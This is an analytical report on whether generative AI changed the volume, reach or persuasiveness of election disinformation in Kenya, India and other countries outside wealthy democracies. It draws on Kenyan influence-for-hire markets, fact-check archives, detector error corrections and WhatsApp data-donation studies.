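# Has generative AI changed election disinformation outside wealthy democracies?

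## What did election disinformation look like before generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Many low- and middle-income countries have held national elections since then, and the question is whether generative AI changed the disinformation their voters encountered. It may have increased the volume of disinformation, meaning how much people produce or circulate in a given period. It may have increased its reach, meaning how many people see a piece of content. Or it may have made the content more persuasive, so that seeing it shifts a voter's beliefs or voting intention more than an older kind of fake would have. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a campaign that posts ten times as many messages to the same few thousand followers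 increases volume but not reach, and a crude forgery can reach more people than a flawless video if more people forward it.

The countries at issue include Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, India and Bangladesh. Not all are full democracies. In Bangladesh, for instance, the main opposition party boycotted the January 2024 election, so false content spread during a contest with only one serious contender.

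Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. Wamunyu and Okal (2022), in *Disinformation Actors, Legislation, Pathways and Responses in Kenya’s Political Sphere*, reproduce a typical case from March 2022, a forged letter in which a Kenyan senator appeared to tell the deputy president that he was defecting to the rival alliance. Misinformation is the wider word and covers false content whatever the intent, including a rumour that a relative forwards in good faith. (Some researchers use it only for the innocent kind.)

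A cheapfake is deceptive content made without AI, often just a real clip with a false date. Before Kenya's 2022 election, TikTok users shared a speech by Barack Obama as a new message about the vote. The speech dated from 2013, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Just who is stirring up disinformation in Africa?* (2022). A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Wamunyu and Okal's Kenyan example of a deepfake is a clip from September 2020 in which the politician Raila Odinga watches his rival William Ruto sing a gospel song. However, their definition does not require AI, and the clip may be a cheapfake because someone could have made it with an ordinary video editor.

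### Kenya's trade in influence, August 2022

Kenya's election on 9 August 2022 is a useful baseline because it took place less than four months before ChatGPT was released. The campaigns of William Ruto, who narrowly won, and Raila Odinga both paid people to post on social media.

Outsiders used to do some of this work. Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy, worked on Uhuru Kenyatta's winning campaigns in 2013 and 2017, and Kenyans heard what it claimed to earn. Local influencers then decided that they could do the job and take the money themselves, according to Allan Cheboi of Code for Africa, a group that tracks online manipulation, in Global Voices' *How to use social media to win an election* (2023). The disinformation in 2022 seems to have been mostly homegrown. Odanga Madung, a researcher for the Mozilla Foundation, told the Institute for Security Studies that it appeared to be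 "100% homegrown", but investigative journalists reported in OCCRP's *Hacks, bots and blackmail* that a secretive foreign group calling itself Team Jorge appeared to have meddled as well.

Gordon Opiyo, a consultant who worked with clients backing Ruto, described the usual procedure in the BBC's *Kenya election*. A planner recruits "microinfluencers", people with 10,000 to 500,000 followers, and gives them a hashtag, photos and talking points in a group chat, while the politician who pays stays well away from the operation. Groups of up to 200 users post together, often through dummy accounts, until Twitter lists the hashtag as trending and other users start to see it. Madung explained in VICE's *Verified Twitter users in Kenya are being paid to spread disinformation* that some organisers took further precautions by sending each influencer a separate brief, renting verified accounts with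 large followings, and paying by mobile money.

The Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation, studied the market for hashtags and tweets, which "carry a price tag" according to *A question of influence?* by Allen, le Roux and Beti. Allen gives the top rates in the ISS's *Africa, beware the dangers that digital influence poses for elections*. The news agency AFP collected other prices in a story carried by Malay Mail (2022) and in interviews with six paid bloggers in Kenya and Nigeria, published in EMEA Tribune's *‘Hashtags for hire’*. The currency conversions below are the outlets' own.

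| Seller in Kenya | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poster | 1,000 shillings (US$7) per campaign; about 50,000 shillings (US$334) a month near the vote | Global Voices |
| Blogger on a presidential campaign | About US$970 to US$2,000 a month | EMEA Tribune |
| Organiser with 70 influencers | At least 50,000 shillings (US$430) a day for a trending hashtag | Malay Mail |
| Strategist, or influencer with nearly a million followers | 5 million shillings (£35,000) from three jobs in a month, shared with smaller influencers | BBC |
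| Top-tier influencer | US$1,000 to US$2,000 per tweet | Institute for Security Studies |

Nearly all of these figures come from people inside the trade, who have reason to make influence sound expensive. The lowest figures are easier to believe than the highest, because separate interviews agree on them. *Disinformation and misinformation during Kenya's 2022 election* (Agbele, 2023), a policy brief for a project of the German research institute SWP, cites a Mozilla estimate in the same range, US$10 to US$15 a day. Even that money was uncertain. One young freelancer told the BBC that political clients quite often failed to pay.

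Human-written posts were evidently already cheap before generative AI, which matters for any argument about its effect. The blogger Cyprian Nyakundi, quoted by Global Voices, estimated that making a hashtag trend took more than 30 accounts and over 1,600 posts in about two hours. At 50,000 shillings for the day, that is about 31 shillings, or 27 US cents, a post, though this estimate is rough because it combines two sellers' figures. Nyakundi said the posts also had to come from separate IP addresses and different locations, and not look copied. A chatbot can write unique posts, but a campaign would still need another source for the addresses, locations and followers.

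### What the networks posted, and what researchers could count

Forged journalism was common in Kenya's 2022 election. The EU Election Observation Mission's *General Elections, 9 August 2022 Final Report* lists doctored newspaper front pages, misleading opinion polls, false quotations, and unverified results under the branding of established media. A blogger who had worked for Odinga told AFP that his team circulated fake covers and that the other side did the same. Campaigners also passed off old photographs as pictures of huge rallies, and someone forged an entire manifesto. These techniques required nothing more advanced than Photoshop.

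The subjects of disinformation changed as the election progressed. In *Case Study on Social Media Analysis of Elections in Kenya*, Gichuhi (2026) divides the campaign into phases. Early posts attacked candidates and alleged plans to rig the vote, and false threats of violence followed as election day approached. During the count, people announced unverified results. Afterwards, the losing side blamed foreign governments.

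The ISS team searched more than eight million Facebook and Twitter documents and found that both main Kenyan campaigns used bots, but that figure is the number of documents searched, not the number of falsehoods. The EU Election Observation Mission identified more than 300 misleading Facebook and Twitter profiles. The closest thing to a rate comes from a monitoring project that Agbele cites. Before the election, an average of 15 per cent of the social media posts it tracked each week contained some false information, and the figure rose to 20 per cent in the first week of September, when the Supreme Court ruled. The rate depends heavily on which posts the project chose to track and includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate lies, so it cannot be taken as the share of disinformation in what Kenyans read.

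Figures for reach are no more reliable. The EU observers found 22 TikTok videos that broke the platform's rules and together had more than seven million views. Mozilla's researchers, studying the same platform in the same campaign, found about 130 misleading videos with just over four million views. The two teams searched differently, and a few very popular videos can account for most of a total. View counts can also overstate how many people were reached, because one person may watch a clip several times. Gichuhi reports that 60 per cent of Kenyans came across information they suspected was deliberately false, a similar share to 2017. That figure may differ from actual exposure, because people can suspect true reports and believe false ones.

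The Kenyan evidence is weakest on persuasion. Agbele argues that disinformation reduced confidence in the election and may have helped to push turnout to its lowest level since 2002. The argument is plausible, but it relies on the disinformation and the decline happening at the same time. Agbele does not compare voters who saw the false content with similar voters who did not, and distrust left over from earlier disputed elections could explain much of the decline. *Uchaguzi Bila Balaa Social Media Listening Analysis* (Ghamaloku and Gichuhi, 2022) offers slight evidence in the other direction. The day before the vote, an edited audio clip on TikTok claimed that a member of parliament would impeach Odinga if he won, and commenters seemed to know that it was doctored. But commenters are a vocal minority, and viewers who believed the clip may have said nothing.

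### Where the content travelled

Around 12 million of Kenya's 50 million people used social media in 2022. According to the EU Election Observation Mission, the campaigns' digital teams used Twitter to shape the national debate and Facebook mainly to address local voters. TikTok was new to Kenyan elections and became the most downloaded app during the campaign. WhatsApp was used to organise supporters and to spread disinformation through networks of groups, a method that Indian parties have used on a far larger scale.

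Researchers saw most of the hashtag trade on Twitter, but far more people used WhatsApp and Facebook. In a 2019 survey that Wamunyu and Okal cite, 88.6 per cent of respondents used WhatsApp, 88.5 per cent used Facebook and 27.9 per cent used Twitter. Some campaigns therefore paid for influence in existing Facebook and WhatsApp groups. One influencer told Global Voices that candidates bought whole Facebook groups so that only favourable posts would appear, and Agbele describes politicians buying off the administrators of WhatsApp groups. Many groups were organised around a single ethnic community, and their members wrote in its language, so most moderators and fact-checkers could not check the messages.

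Private messaging on WhatsApp is hard to study because the app encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, and it has no public feed to search. Researchers can see only the groups they have joined and the messages users choose to share with them. According to Wamunyu and Okal, false posts often start in WhatsApp groups and only later appear on public platforms, so a study of public posts may miss both the origin of a rumour and much of its audience.

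Researchers could see only part of what circulated even on open platforms. Ghamaloku and Gichuhi's study, a joint project of the peacebuilding organisations Search for Common Ground and Build Up, covered five coastal counties and Garissa from mid-July to mid-September 2022 and gathered 140,573 Facebook posts and 4,133 TikTok videos. These counts don't show how much more political content Facebook carried, because Facebook's owner offered a tool for collecting public posts, while TikTok offered none and the team had to improvise one. The team also left material in several local languages untranslated, although much of the hostility in the region ran along ethnic lines.

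Disinformation also spreads offline. Agbele uses the term "pavement media" for news that people pass on by word of mouth in the street, some of which began online. Wamunyu and Okal write that radio, leaflets and pamphlets also carry disinformation in rural areas with poor internet access. A fake with 500 views on a phone may reach many more people by evening, and platforms' view counts won't include them.

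### The elections and the tools

The elections that matter most here took place as the tools were changing quickly.

| Election | Date | Generative AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | August 2022 | Before ChatGPT; image generators only just opening to the public |
| Nigeria | February 2023 | ChatGPT three months old |
| Bangladesh | January 2024 | Chatbots, image generators and voice cloning widely available |
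| India; South Africa | April to June 2024; May 2024 | The same kinds of tool, in improved versions |
| Bangladesh | February 2026 | Realistic video generators in common use |

Bangladesh is the only country here that voted both before and after realistic AI-generated video arrived. Comparing different countries, such as Kenya in 2022 and India in 2024, is riskier because they differ in their parties, languages and media as well as in the software available.

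More than 65 elections were due worldwide in 2024, and warnings about AI multiplied beforehand. In the Institute for Security Studies' (ISS) 2023 summary of the Kenyan research, Allen predicted that influence operations would move faster and spread more widely, and that there might be a global arms race in AI-assisted campaigning. One of the influencers the ISS interviewed said that tools such as ChatGPT would "greatly assist" his future work. Before South Africa's vote, the ISS's *Risks of digital influence* warned that AI-made falsehoods would spread faster than official denials. These forecasts were mainly about quantity and speed. They did not explain how the additional messages would reach more readers in a market where clients were already paying for followers, trending slots and access to groups.

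Kenya's influencers did take up generative AI. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) documents a campaign in which accounts flooded X (formerly Twitter) with near-identical posts and images that appeared to be AI-generated. More than fifty of the accounts seemed to belong to an initiative run by a marketing firm, which was still hiring people to post.

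## What would count as good evidence that AI made a difference?

The Kenyan accounts that attacked protesters in 2024 posted images that appeared to be AI-generated. This is good evidence that somebody used AI, but not that AI made the campaign bigger or more effective. Kenyan influencers had run similar operations in 2022 with old photographs and Photoshop, and they could have done so again.

To say that AI made a difference is to compare what happened in an election with what would have happened without generative AI. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from something they can observe, such as an earlier election or a group of people who saw a different version of the same message. A striking deepfake doesn't provide that comparison, even if millions of people watched it. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political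 Campaigns*, mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for his defeat. He may have been right, but if his opponents had run an ordinary attack advertisement instead, he might have lost just as many votes.

### What each claim needs

*Don't Panic Yet*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's review of the debate about AI and elections, separates the quantity of misinformation from its quality. Reach should also be considered separately, because claims about quantity, quality and reach each need different evidence.

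To support a claim about the volume of disinformation, researchers need to measure a defined body of content in the same way before and after the tools became available, such as every post by a list of candidates or every image in a fixed set of WhatsApp groups. Gueorguieva and colleagues come close to this for the United States. They gathered websites, emails and X posts from 2023 to 2025 for a list of 12,977 candidates, ran the same detection software on all of it, and found that AI use rose. In most types of race, the clear rise came between 2024 and 2025. However, their data start after ChatGPT's release and cover campaign material in general, most of which is presumably not disinformation. Their measure is also close to an AI share, the fraction of a defined body of content that people made or altered with generative AI. An AI share can rise while the volume of disinformation stays flat,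 so a study of volume has to count the non-AI items as well.

Two elections also differ in ways unrelated to AI. One may be closer, or a new platform may have arrived, as TikTok did in Kenya in 2022. A comparison group helps separate these differences from the effect of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether state laws on deceptive AI content were associated with less AI use by comparing candidates in a state before and after its law took effect with candidates elsewhere in the same years. A nationwide rise in AI use would affect both groups, so it wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the law. Across all offices, they found no clear association. The same design could work for generative AI itself if the tools became usable at different times in otherwise similar places, for example because they worked well in one language earlier than in another.

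To judge whether AI increased reach, researchers need exposure data for AI and non-AI items matched on topic, source and date, because differences in these can distort a comparison of average audiences. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) studied 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that X users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. On average, the AI-generated posts received 40 per cent more impressions than the others. The gap fell to 12 per cent after adjustment for topic, type of media, the size and age of the account, the month and several other differences.

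Some of that 12 per cent may still have nothing to do with AI, because an adjustment can remove only the differences researchers measured. Falsehoods that nobody flagged are missing from the data. A larger average audience for AI posts also doesn't mean that disinformation as a whole reached more people, since users may have looked at AI posts instead of other false ones.

Showing that AI made a message more persuasive requires an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to see either an AI-made message or a non-AI version of it, then ask everyone about their beliefs or voting intentions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the version they saw. Researchers also need a third group that sees no message to tell whether either version persuaded anyone.

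Such trials have to be large. If half of the people who see the non-AI version believe the claim, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference. For a two-point difference they need about 9,800.

Tests of whether people can recognise AI content don't measure whether they believe it, since a reader can think a person wrote a post and still not believe it. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), for example, British participants read posts about a member of parliament misusing campaign funds and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one.

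### The biases of the available data

Most of the available evidence comes from records that someone compiled for another purpose. A fact-check archive, for instance, contains only the claims that a fact-checking organisation chose to investigate and publish on. According to Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, staff at the British organisation Full Fact look for claims that are popular, potentially harmful or useful for teaching the public about a tactic, and they don't publish every inconclusive investigation. Many falsehoods are never fact-checked. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) reports that researchers found fact-checks for 63 of 135 false or misleading narratives from the 2022 US elections.

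Fact-checkers' attention shifts, which distorts comparisons over time in a way that a constant gap in coverage mostly would not. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *AMMeBa*, analysed 135,838 English-language fact-checks and found that AI images were rare until spring 2023, then rose sharply through November, when their data ended. The average number of fact-checks per AI image, which they called the "Hype Index", spiked in early 2023, around the time of a viral fake picture of Pope Francis, and soon fell back to about the level for other manipulated images. They concluded that the rise in AI images reflected both real growth and a change in what fact-checkers cared about. Removing duplicate checks, as they did, solves only part of the problem, because fact-checkers excited about AI may also check obscure AI images they would otherwise have ignored.

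The organisations themselves have changed since then. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 38.3 per cent of organisations reported cutting full-time staff in 2025, and the share covering elections and political claims fell from 95.6 to 87.6 per cent. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes a model for choosing claims by their likely harm, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried out since 2024. The model may well improve their work, but if an organisation adopts it between two elections, its archives from those elections will be harder to compare.

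The threshold for calling something AI also matters. Confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24 per cent of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. But the verdict was unequivocal in only 33 of the 112 cases that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined. Counting only those would reduce the 24 per cent to about 7, and comparing that with the earlier 8 per cent, which includes suspected cases, would lead to the wrong conclusion that nothing had changed.

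An incident list is a collection of known cases of AI use in elections, gathered from news reports and submissions. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Zürich, compiled one of the largest. Its report *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It lists 215 incidents, with at least one in four-fifths of the countries. Such lists can show how widely people used AI, but not how much it mattered, because they contain no non-AI items for comparison.

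Incident lists also depend on what reporters notice. IPIE (2025) drew its cases from global media. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024) describes how the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database began with prominent cases in English-language news and social media and followed links from there. Its staff later added weekly checks of five platforms, but *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reports that the cases were still mainly in English and often American. A Hausa voice clone that no English-language outlet covered would probably be missing. Another reason for gaps, according to the German research institute DGAP, is that campaigns have little incentive to admit to using AI.

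Social media and AI companies publish reports on covert networks, groups of accounts that hide who runs them and post in coordination. The companies can see data that outsiders can't, including login records and how many people saw the posts. But they report only the networks they caught and chose to describe, and a rise in cases may mean only that they hired more investigators. Platforms' labels for AI content are also a weak guide. Gueorguieva and colleagues reviewed 505 X posts with images that their detector had flagged as AI and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform on any of them. But many of the flagged images may not have been AI, so this result is hard to interpret.

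Surveys can include people who are missing from online data, such as those who hear about a video from a neighbour. But asking whether people have seen a deepfake has the same weakness as asking Kenyans about suspected falsehoods, because the answers depend on what people recognise as fake. News stories about deepfakes may also increase the number who say yes. A better survey would show people specific clips and ask which they remember, including a few that never circulated, to measure false memories.

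Data donation, in which users agree to share messages from their own phones with researchers, comes closest to recording what people receive. Researchers have used it to study WhatsApp in India. It captures ordinary and true messages along with false ones, so researchers can calculate what share of all the donated messages is AI-generated. But people who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse, and campaign workers paid to spread disinformation have a good reason to refuse.

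### What a tipline captured in India in 2021

A tipline is a number or account to which the public sends suspicious content for checking. Six Indian fact-checking organisations, working together as the Ekta consortium, each ran one on WhatsApp during the 2021 elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) analyses messages sent to these tiplines between March and May. The messages predate ChatGPT, so the study is useful mainly for showing what people do and don't send to tiplines.

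The researchers studied only text, which made up about 37.6 per cent of tips, so they would have missed any deepfakes sent as images, audio or video. They began with 950 text claims that the organisations had checked. After cleaning the data and keeping only languages with more than 100 checked claims, they had 580 claims from 451 users. Only 143 of these were about the election. Another 215 were about COVID-19, which was then killing large numbers of people in India, and the rest covered other topics.

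The fact-checkers rated 105 of the 580 claims false, 33 partly false and 58 true. The other 384 were mostly out of scope, inconclusive or too vague to check. They rated about 24 per cent of the election claims false or partly false, which is only around 34 messages from three months of tips to six organisations.

The languages are a bigger problem than the numbers. Shahi and Hale's three languages were English, Hindi and Telugu. Assamese, Malayalam, Tamil and Bengali, the main languages of the four states that voted, all had too few checked claims to qualify. Telugu is spoken mainly in Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, which held no state election that year. Fifty-nine enthusiastic users also had a large influence on the data, sending 189 of the claims. If a few of them had become interested in AI videos, the AI share of claims sent to a similar tipline could have jumped without any change in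 what other Indians received.

Tiplines capture popular images better than popular text. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) compared a tipline from India's 2019 general election with messages from large public WhatsApp groups. Of the images shared more than 100 times in those groups, 67 per cent also appeared on the tipline, compared with 23 per cent of equally popular text messages. Published fact-checks matched even less of the popular text, 12 of 119 clusters. About 80 per cent of the most-shared images reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups.

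Tiplines are a biased way to measure AI's role, though, because people send in what they suspect. A convincing deepfake may therefore bring in no tips, even if a clumsy one brings in hundreds. Researchers could track a change between elections only if the same organisations ran their tiplines in the same languages with similar publicity, and if the analysis included videos.

### Small samples

Studies often find only a few AI-made items, which makes their estimates of AI's share less precise. Suppose researchers examine a random sample of 1,858 messages and find 20 made with AI, or 1.1 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the true share is between about 0.7 and 1.7 per cent, which is a fairly good estimate. If they instead find 2 in a random sample of 21, the measured share is 9.5 per cent, but the range is about 3 to 29 per cent. The second measured share is nearly nine times the first,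 but the sample is too small to estimate the true share precisely.

A small sample can also miss AI-made items entirely. If 8 per cent of all items were AI-made, a random sample of 36 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The Indian tipline data, with around 34 false or partly false election claims, would have the same limitation.

Comparing two elections takes a larger sample than measuring one. Researchers need about 2,300 items from each election to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the AI share from 1 to 2 per cent. All these calculations assume a random sample of independent items. Fact-checks are not a random sample, and ten versions of one viral video are not independent, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than the published range.

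### When the detector is wrong

Researchers who use detection software also have to correct for its mistakes. Sensitivity is the proportion of AI items that the detector flags as AI. Specificity is the proportion of non-AI items that it correctly leaves unflagged. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a study of scientific papers, gives a standard correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

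true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If 100 of 10,000 items are AI-made, a detector with 50 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity will flag 50 of them. It will also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 9,900 items, or 495. The measured share is then 545 of 10,000, or about 5.5 per cent, when the true share is 1 per cent, and about nine in ten of the flagged items are false positives. The formula recovers the true share: (0.0545 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0045 / 0.45 = 0.01.

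The correction works only if researchers know the specificity very accurately. In this example, they would estimate a true share of about 3 per cent if they believed the specificity was 96 per cent, but about minus 1 per cent if they believed it was 94 per cent. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains, the estimate turns negative whenever the measured share is lower than the false-positive rate (1 minus the specificity).

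This happens with real data. Gueorguieva and colleagues' detector flagged 6.1 per cent of 104,562 campaign images as AI. They had tested it on 340 images, half of them AI-made, and report that false positives made up 5.2 per cent of all 340, or about 18 images. Only the 170 non-AI images could produce false positives, so the detector wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of them. Because that is higher than the 6.1 per cent flagged in the campaigns, the formula gives a negative share. The detector probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary campaign photographs than it made in the test, but until someone checks this, 6.1 per cent is not a usable estimate of the share that was AI-made.

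A change in the measured share of AI-generated images over time is more reliable evidence than the share at any one time. If the detector's error rates stay constant, a rise in the measured share still means a rise in the true share. But the error rates may change, because a detector that catches images from older generators can miss those from newer ones.

Researchers can measure false positives by running the detector on content from before the tools existed, when practically every hit must be a mistake. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* uses papers from 2020 to 2022 for this. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses 30 collections of web pages that predate capable language models, and estimates accuracy separately for English and non-English text and for texts of different lengths. Anyone studying posts in Swahili or Bengali would need separate figures too. Posts that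 researchers collected during Kenya's 2022 election could provide them for that country.

### Substitution

Even a perfect count of AI items would not account for substitution, which is when people use AI to make something they would otherwise have made another way. In an invented example, researchers using the same method find 100 pieces of disinformation in one election and 130 in the next, and the number made with AI rises from 4 to 13. AI items have more than tripled, and their share has risen from 4 to 10 per cent. But 21 of the 30 extra items were made without AI, so AI accounts for at most 9 of them. If the makers of those 9 would otherwise have produced cheapfakes, AI accounts for none of the increase.

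AI posts may well replace human-written ones in a market like Kenya's, where campaigns could already buy posts written by people for roughly 27 US cents each. There is a hint of similar substitution among images in Dufour and colleagues' data. AI images became much more common among fact-checked claims in 2023, but the proportion of claims that relied on images did not rise. That is what one might expect if AI images were partly replacing other images. The evidence is weak, because these are proportions of what fact-checkers chose to cover, and video was growing at the same time.

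Following the same accounts over time would be more informative than comparing totals. If an account used to post five doctored newspaper covers a week and now posts five AI-made ones, its owner has changed tools. If it now posts twenty, AI may have increased its output, though the owner may also have found a richer client. Researchers could check whether similar accounts that did not adopt AI also began posting more.

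The table lists the evidence that would count for and against a change in each outcome. A study that finds no difference counts against a change only if it was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

| Outcome | What to compare | Would count for a change | Would count against a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | All disinformation in the same body of content before and after the tools became available, and in a comparison group that made little use of AI | The total rises by more than in the comparison group, and accounts that adopted AI produce the extra items | AI items increase but the total does not, or the total rises just as much in the comparison group |
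| Reach | Exposure to AI and non-AI items matched on topic, source and date, plus total exposure to disinformation | AI items reach more people than their matches, and total exposure rises too | Matched items reach similar audiences, or AI items gain only the views that other disinformation loses |
| Persuasiveness | Beliefs or voting intentions of people who saw, at random, an AI version, a non-AI version or neither | The AI version changes more minds than the non-AI version | Both versions have nearly the same effect, or neither has any |

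## How much of what spread on WhatsApp in India was made with AI?

In the best-known study of WhatsApp in India, *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024), about 1 per cent of viral messages contained AI-generated content. Nature published the study on 6 June 2024, two days after India counted the votes in its general election, so it is easy to mistake for a study of that election. The messages date from August to October 2023, more than five months before voting began, but *India’s Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) cites the study as evidence about the general election.

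### The Uttar Pradesh study

Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University and Simon Chauchard of Universidad Carlos III de Madrid asked nearly 500 WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state with more than 220 million people, to donate data. They chose the users to represent the state's mix of ages, religions and castes. Software downloaded new messages from the donors' non-personal groups, and the researchers removed personal identifiers before storing anything. Over three months they gathered around two million messages, mostly from private groups, and many of the messages had nothing to do with politics.

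To find the messages that had spread furthest, the researchers used WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label, which the app adds to a message that has passed through a chain of at least five forwards since the original sender. The label reflects the length of the chain, not the number of people who saw the message, which WhatsApp does not disclose. In this sample, 1,858 messages carried the label.

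Garimella and Chauchard examined all 1,858 messages by hand, because no automated method could yet identify AI content on that scale. They looked for visible signs such as odd textures and unnatural blending, and asked specialists to judge whether items were authentic. Fewer than two dozen messages, or at most 1.2 per cent, contained AI-generated content.

Some of these items were plainly deceptive. One set of images was presented as showing a spotless, futuristic railway station in Ayodhya, the city where Hindu nationalists demolished a mosque in 1992 to build a temple to the god Ram. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that governs India, often promotes modern infrastructure, but the researchers had no direct evidence of who made or spread the images. The researchers also found fabricated scenes from the war in Gaza.

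Other items are harder to call disinformation. In some videos, muscular Hindu saints made offensive statements about Muslims. These are hate speech, but few viewers would take the saints for real people. Some pictures glorified Hindu deities. Garimella's earlier preprint from the same project, *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, also lists an inspirational video, an erotic one and a meme about Mahatma Gandhi. Fewer than two dozen items were therefore both AI-made and political disinformation, perhaps far fewer.

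### What the 1 per cent leaves out

The 1 per cent is a share of viral messages on every subject, not of disinformation alone. Calculating the AI share of disinformation would require knowing how many of the 1,858 messages were false, and the Nature article does not give that number. In Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024), Garimella said that fact-checkers had already dealt with 40 per cent of the viral content people were forwarding. If all of that content was false, AI items would make up no more than about 3 per cent of viral falsehoods. But the 40 per cent was a remark in an interview, and some of the content that fact-checkers examine turns out to be true.

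The figure also excludes text and audio. AI-written text could have been common without the researchers knowing, because they looked for visual flaws such as odd textures. Leaving out audio may matter more, since cloned voices were the main type of AI fake that Indian fact-checkers found in 2024. The researchers could also have missed AI images and videos that had no visible flaws, and they accept that 1 per cent may be slightly too low.

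Garimella argues in the preprint that a sample of viral messages should include anything that spread very widely. This is reasonable for a picture that circulates across the whole state, but a fake aimed at one constituency might never reach the donors' groups, and a message personalised for each recipient would probably never be forwarded five times. It is also impossible to tell from the study whether people made very little AI content in 2023 or made plenty that nobody wanted to forward.

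The donors were also not in the middle of an election campaign. Five Indian states voted in November 2023, but Uttar Pradesh, where the donors lived, was not one of them. Garimella and Chauchard write that AI content seems to have remained rare during the 2024 general election, and that their continued monitoring detected no significant spike in its use for campaigning. They do not say how many messages they checked for this or how many contained AI content. While voting was under way, Garimella told Context that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated. He was in a better position than almost anyone to judge and would surely have noticed a tenfold increase, but he might have missed a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

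The earlier preprint covers the same three months but describes about 400 users, more than a million pieces of content and over 2,000 viral items, of which fewer than a dozen were AI-made. That is under 0.6 per cent, about half the later figure. It also calls the donors a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could easily recruit, whereas the Nature article describes a representative one. The researchers may simply have added donors and rechecked the material between versions. Both shares are small, but they differ by only about a dozen items, so the result depends heavily on a handful of judgements.

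Garimella's team has since collected data that could show how much of what spread in 2024 was made with AI. Nemani and Garimella's *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* describes a much larger donation drive at 100 locations across Uttar Pradesh from April to September 2024. In it, 3,127 donors gave over 5.5 million messages, including 55,936 that WhatsApp had labelled as forwarded many times. Local annotators marked whether each of 16,379 messages was, for example, misleading, hateful or political.

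However, the paper doesn't report what share of messages were made with AI. It tested whether AI models could do the annotators' job, and they did it poorly for misleading claims. Checking about 2,600 randomly chosen viral messages by hand, using the 2023 method, would probably be enough to detect a rise in the AI share from 1 to 2 per cent. This seems to be the easiest way to improve the evidence on India, because the messages have already been collected. The researchers would need to count repeated copies the same way in both years. About 1 per cent of all messages were labelled viral in 2024, compared with about 0.1 per cent in 2023, and a change in how copies were counted could be one reason.

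### What Indian fact-checkers counted in 2024

Fact-checkers examined claims from across India during the election itself. They checked only claims that somebody already suspected, so we shouldn't expect the share made with AI to match the share found on WhatsApp.

Project Shakti was a network of publishers and fact-checkers set up for the election. DataLEADS led it with support from the Google News Initiative, according to Google's *Partnering with news publishers and fact checkers to tackle misinformation*. Gupta and Mathews report that only 2 per cent of the stories the project reviewed were related to deepfakes or other AI-generated content, but they do not give the number of stories. NDTV's *Learnings From A Collaborative Effort To Protect Democracy From Misinformation* reports that the project produced more than 6,600 fact-checks in over ten languages, and 2 per cent of that would be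 about 130. But the project was meant to share and translate checks between newsrooms, so the 6,600 may include many versions of the same check.

*2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) gives a more detailed breakdown of the 258 election fact-checks that BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, published in English, Hindi and Bangla between 1 March and 31 May. Twelve of them, or 4.7 per cent, involved AI, while 111 involved old or unrelated footage passed off as recent and 53 involved cropped clips, doctored images and similar edits. Even if the 258 were a random sample from a much larger pool, the AI share of that pool could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per cent.

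BOOM was a member of Project Shakti, so the two counts probably share some checks and are not independent. BOOM's higher share may reflect better access to detection tools. It could send suspicious clips to outside specialists, which may have been harder for the fact-checking desks that publishers started during the project. NDTV reported at least 67 such desks.

Nine of BOOM's twelve AI items used cloned voices, and the other three were deepfake videos. In one of the voice clones, Mamata Banerjee, then chief minister of West Bengal, appeared to sing a Hindu devotional song associated with her rivals in the BJP. In another, Rahul Gandhi appeared to resign from Congress, the main opposition party. Days before Delhi voted, two videos used cloned voices of news anchors to announce invented opinion polls that put a local candidate ahead.

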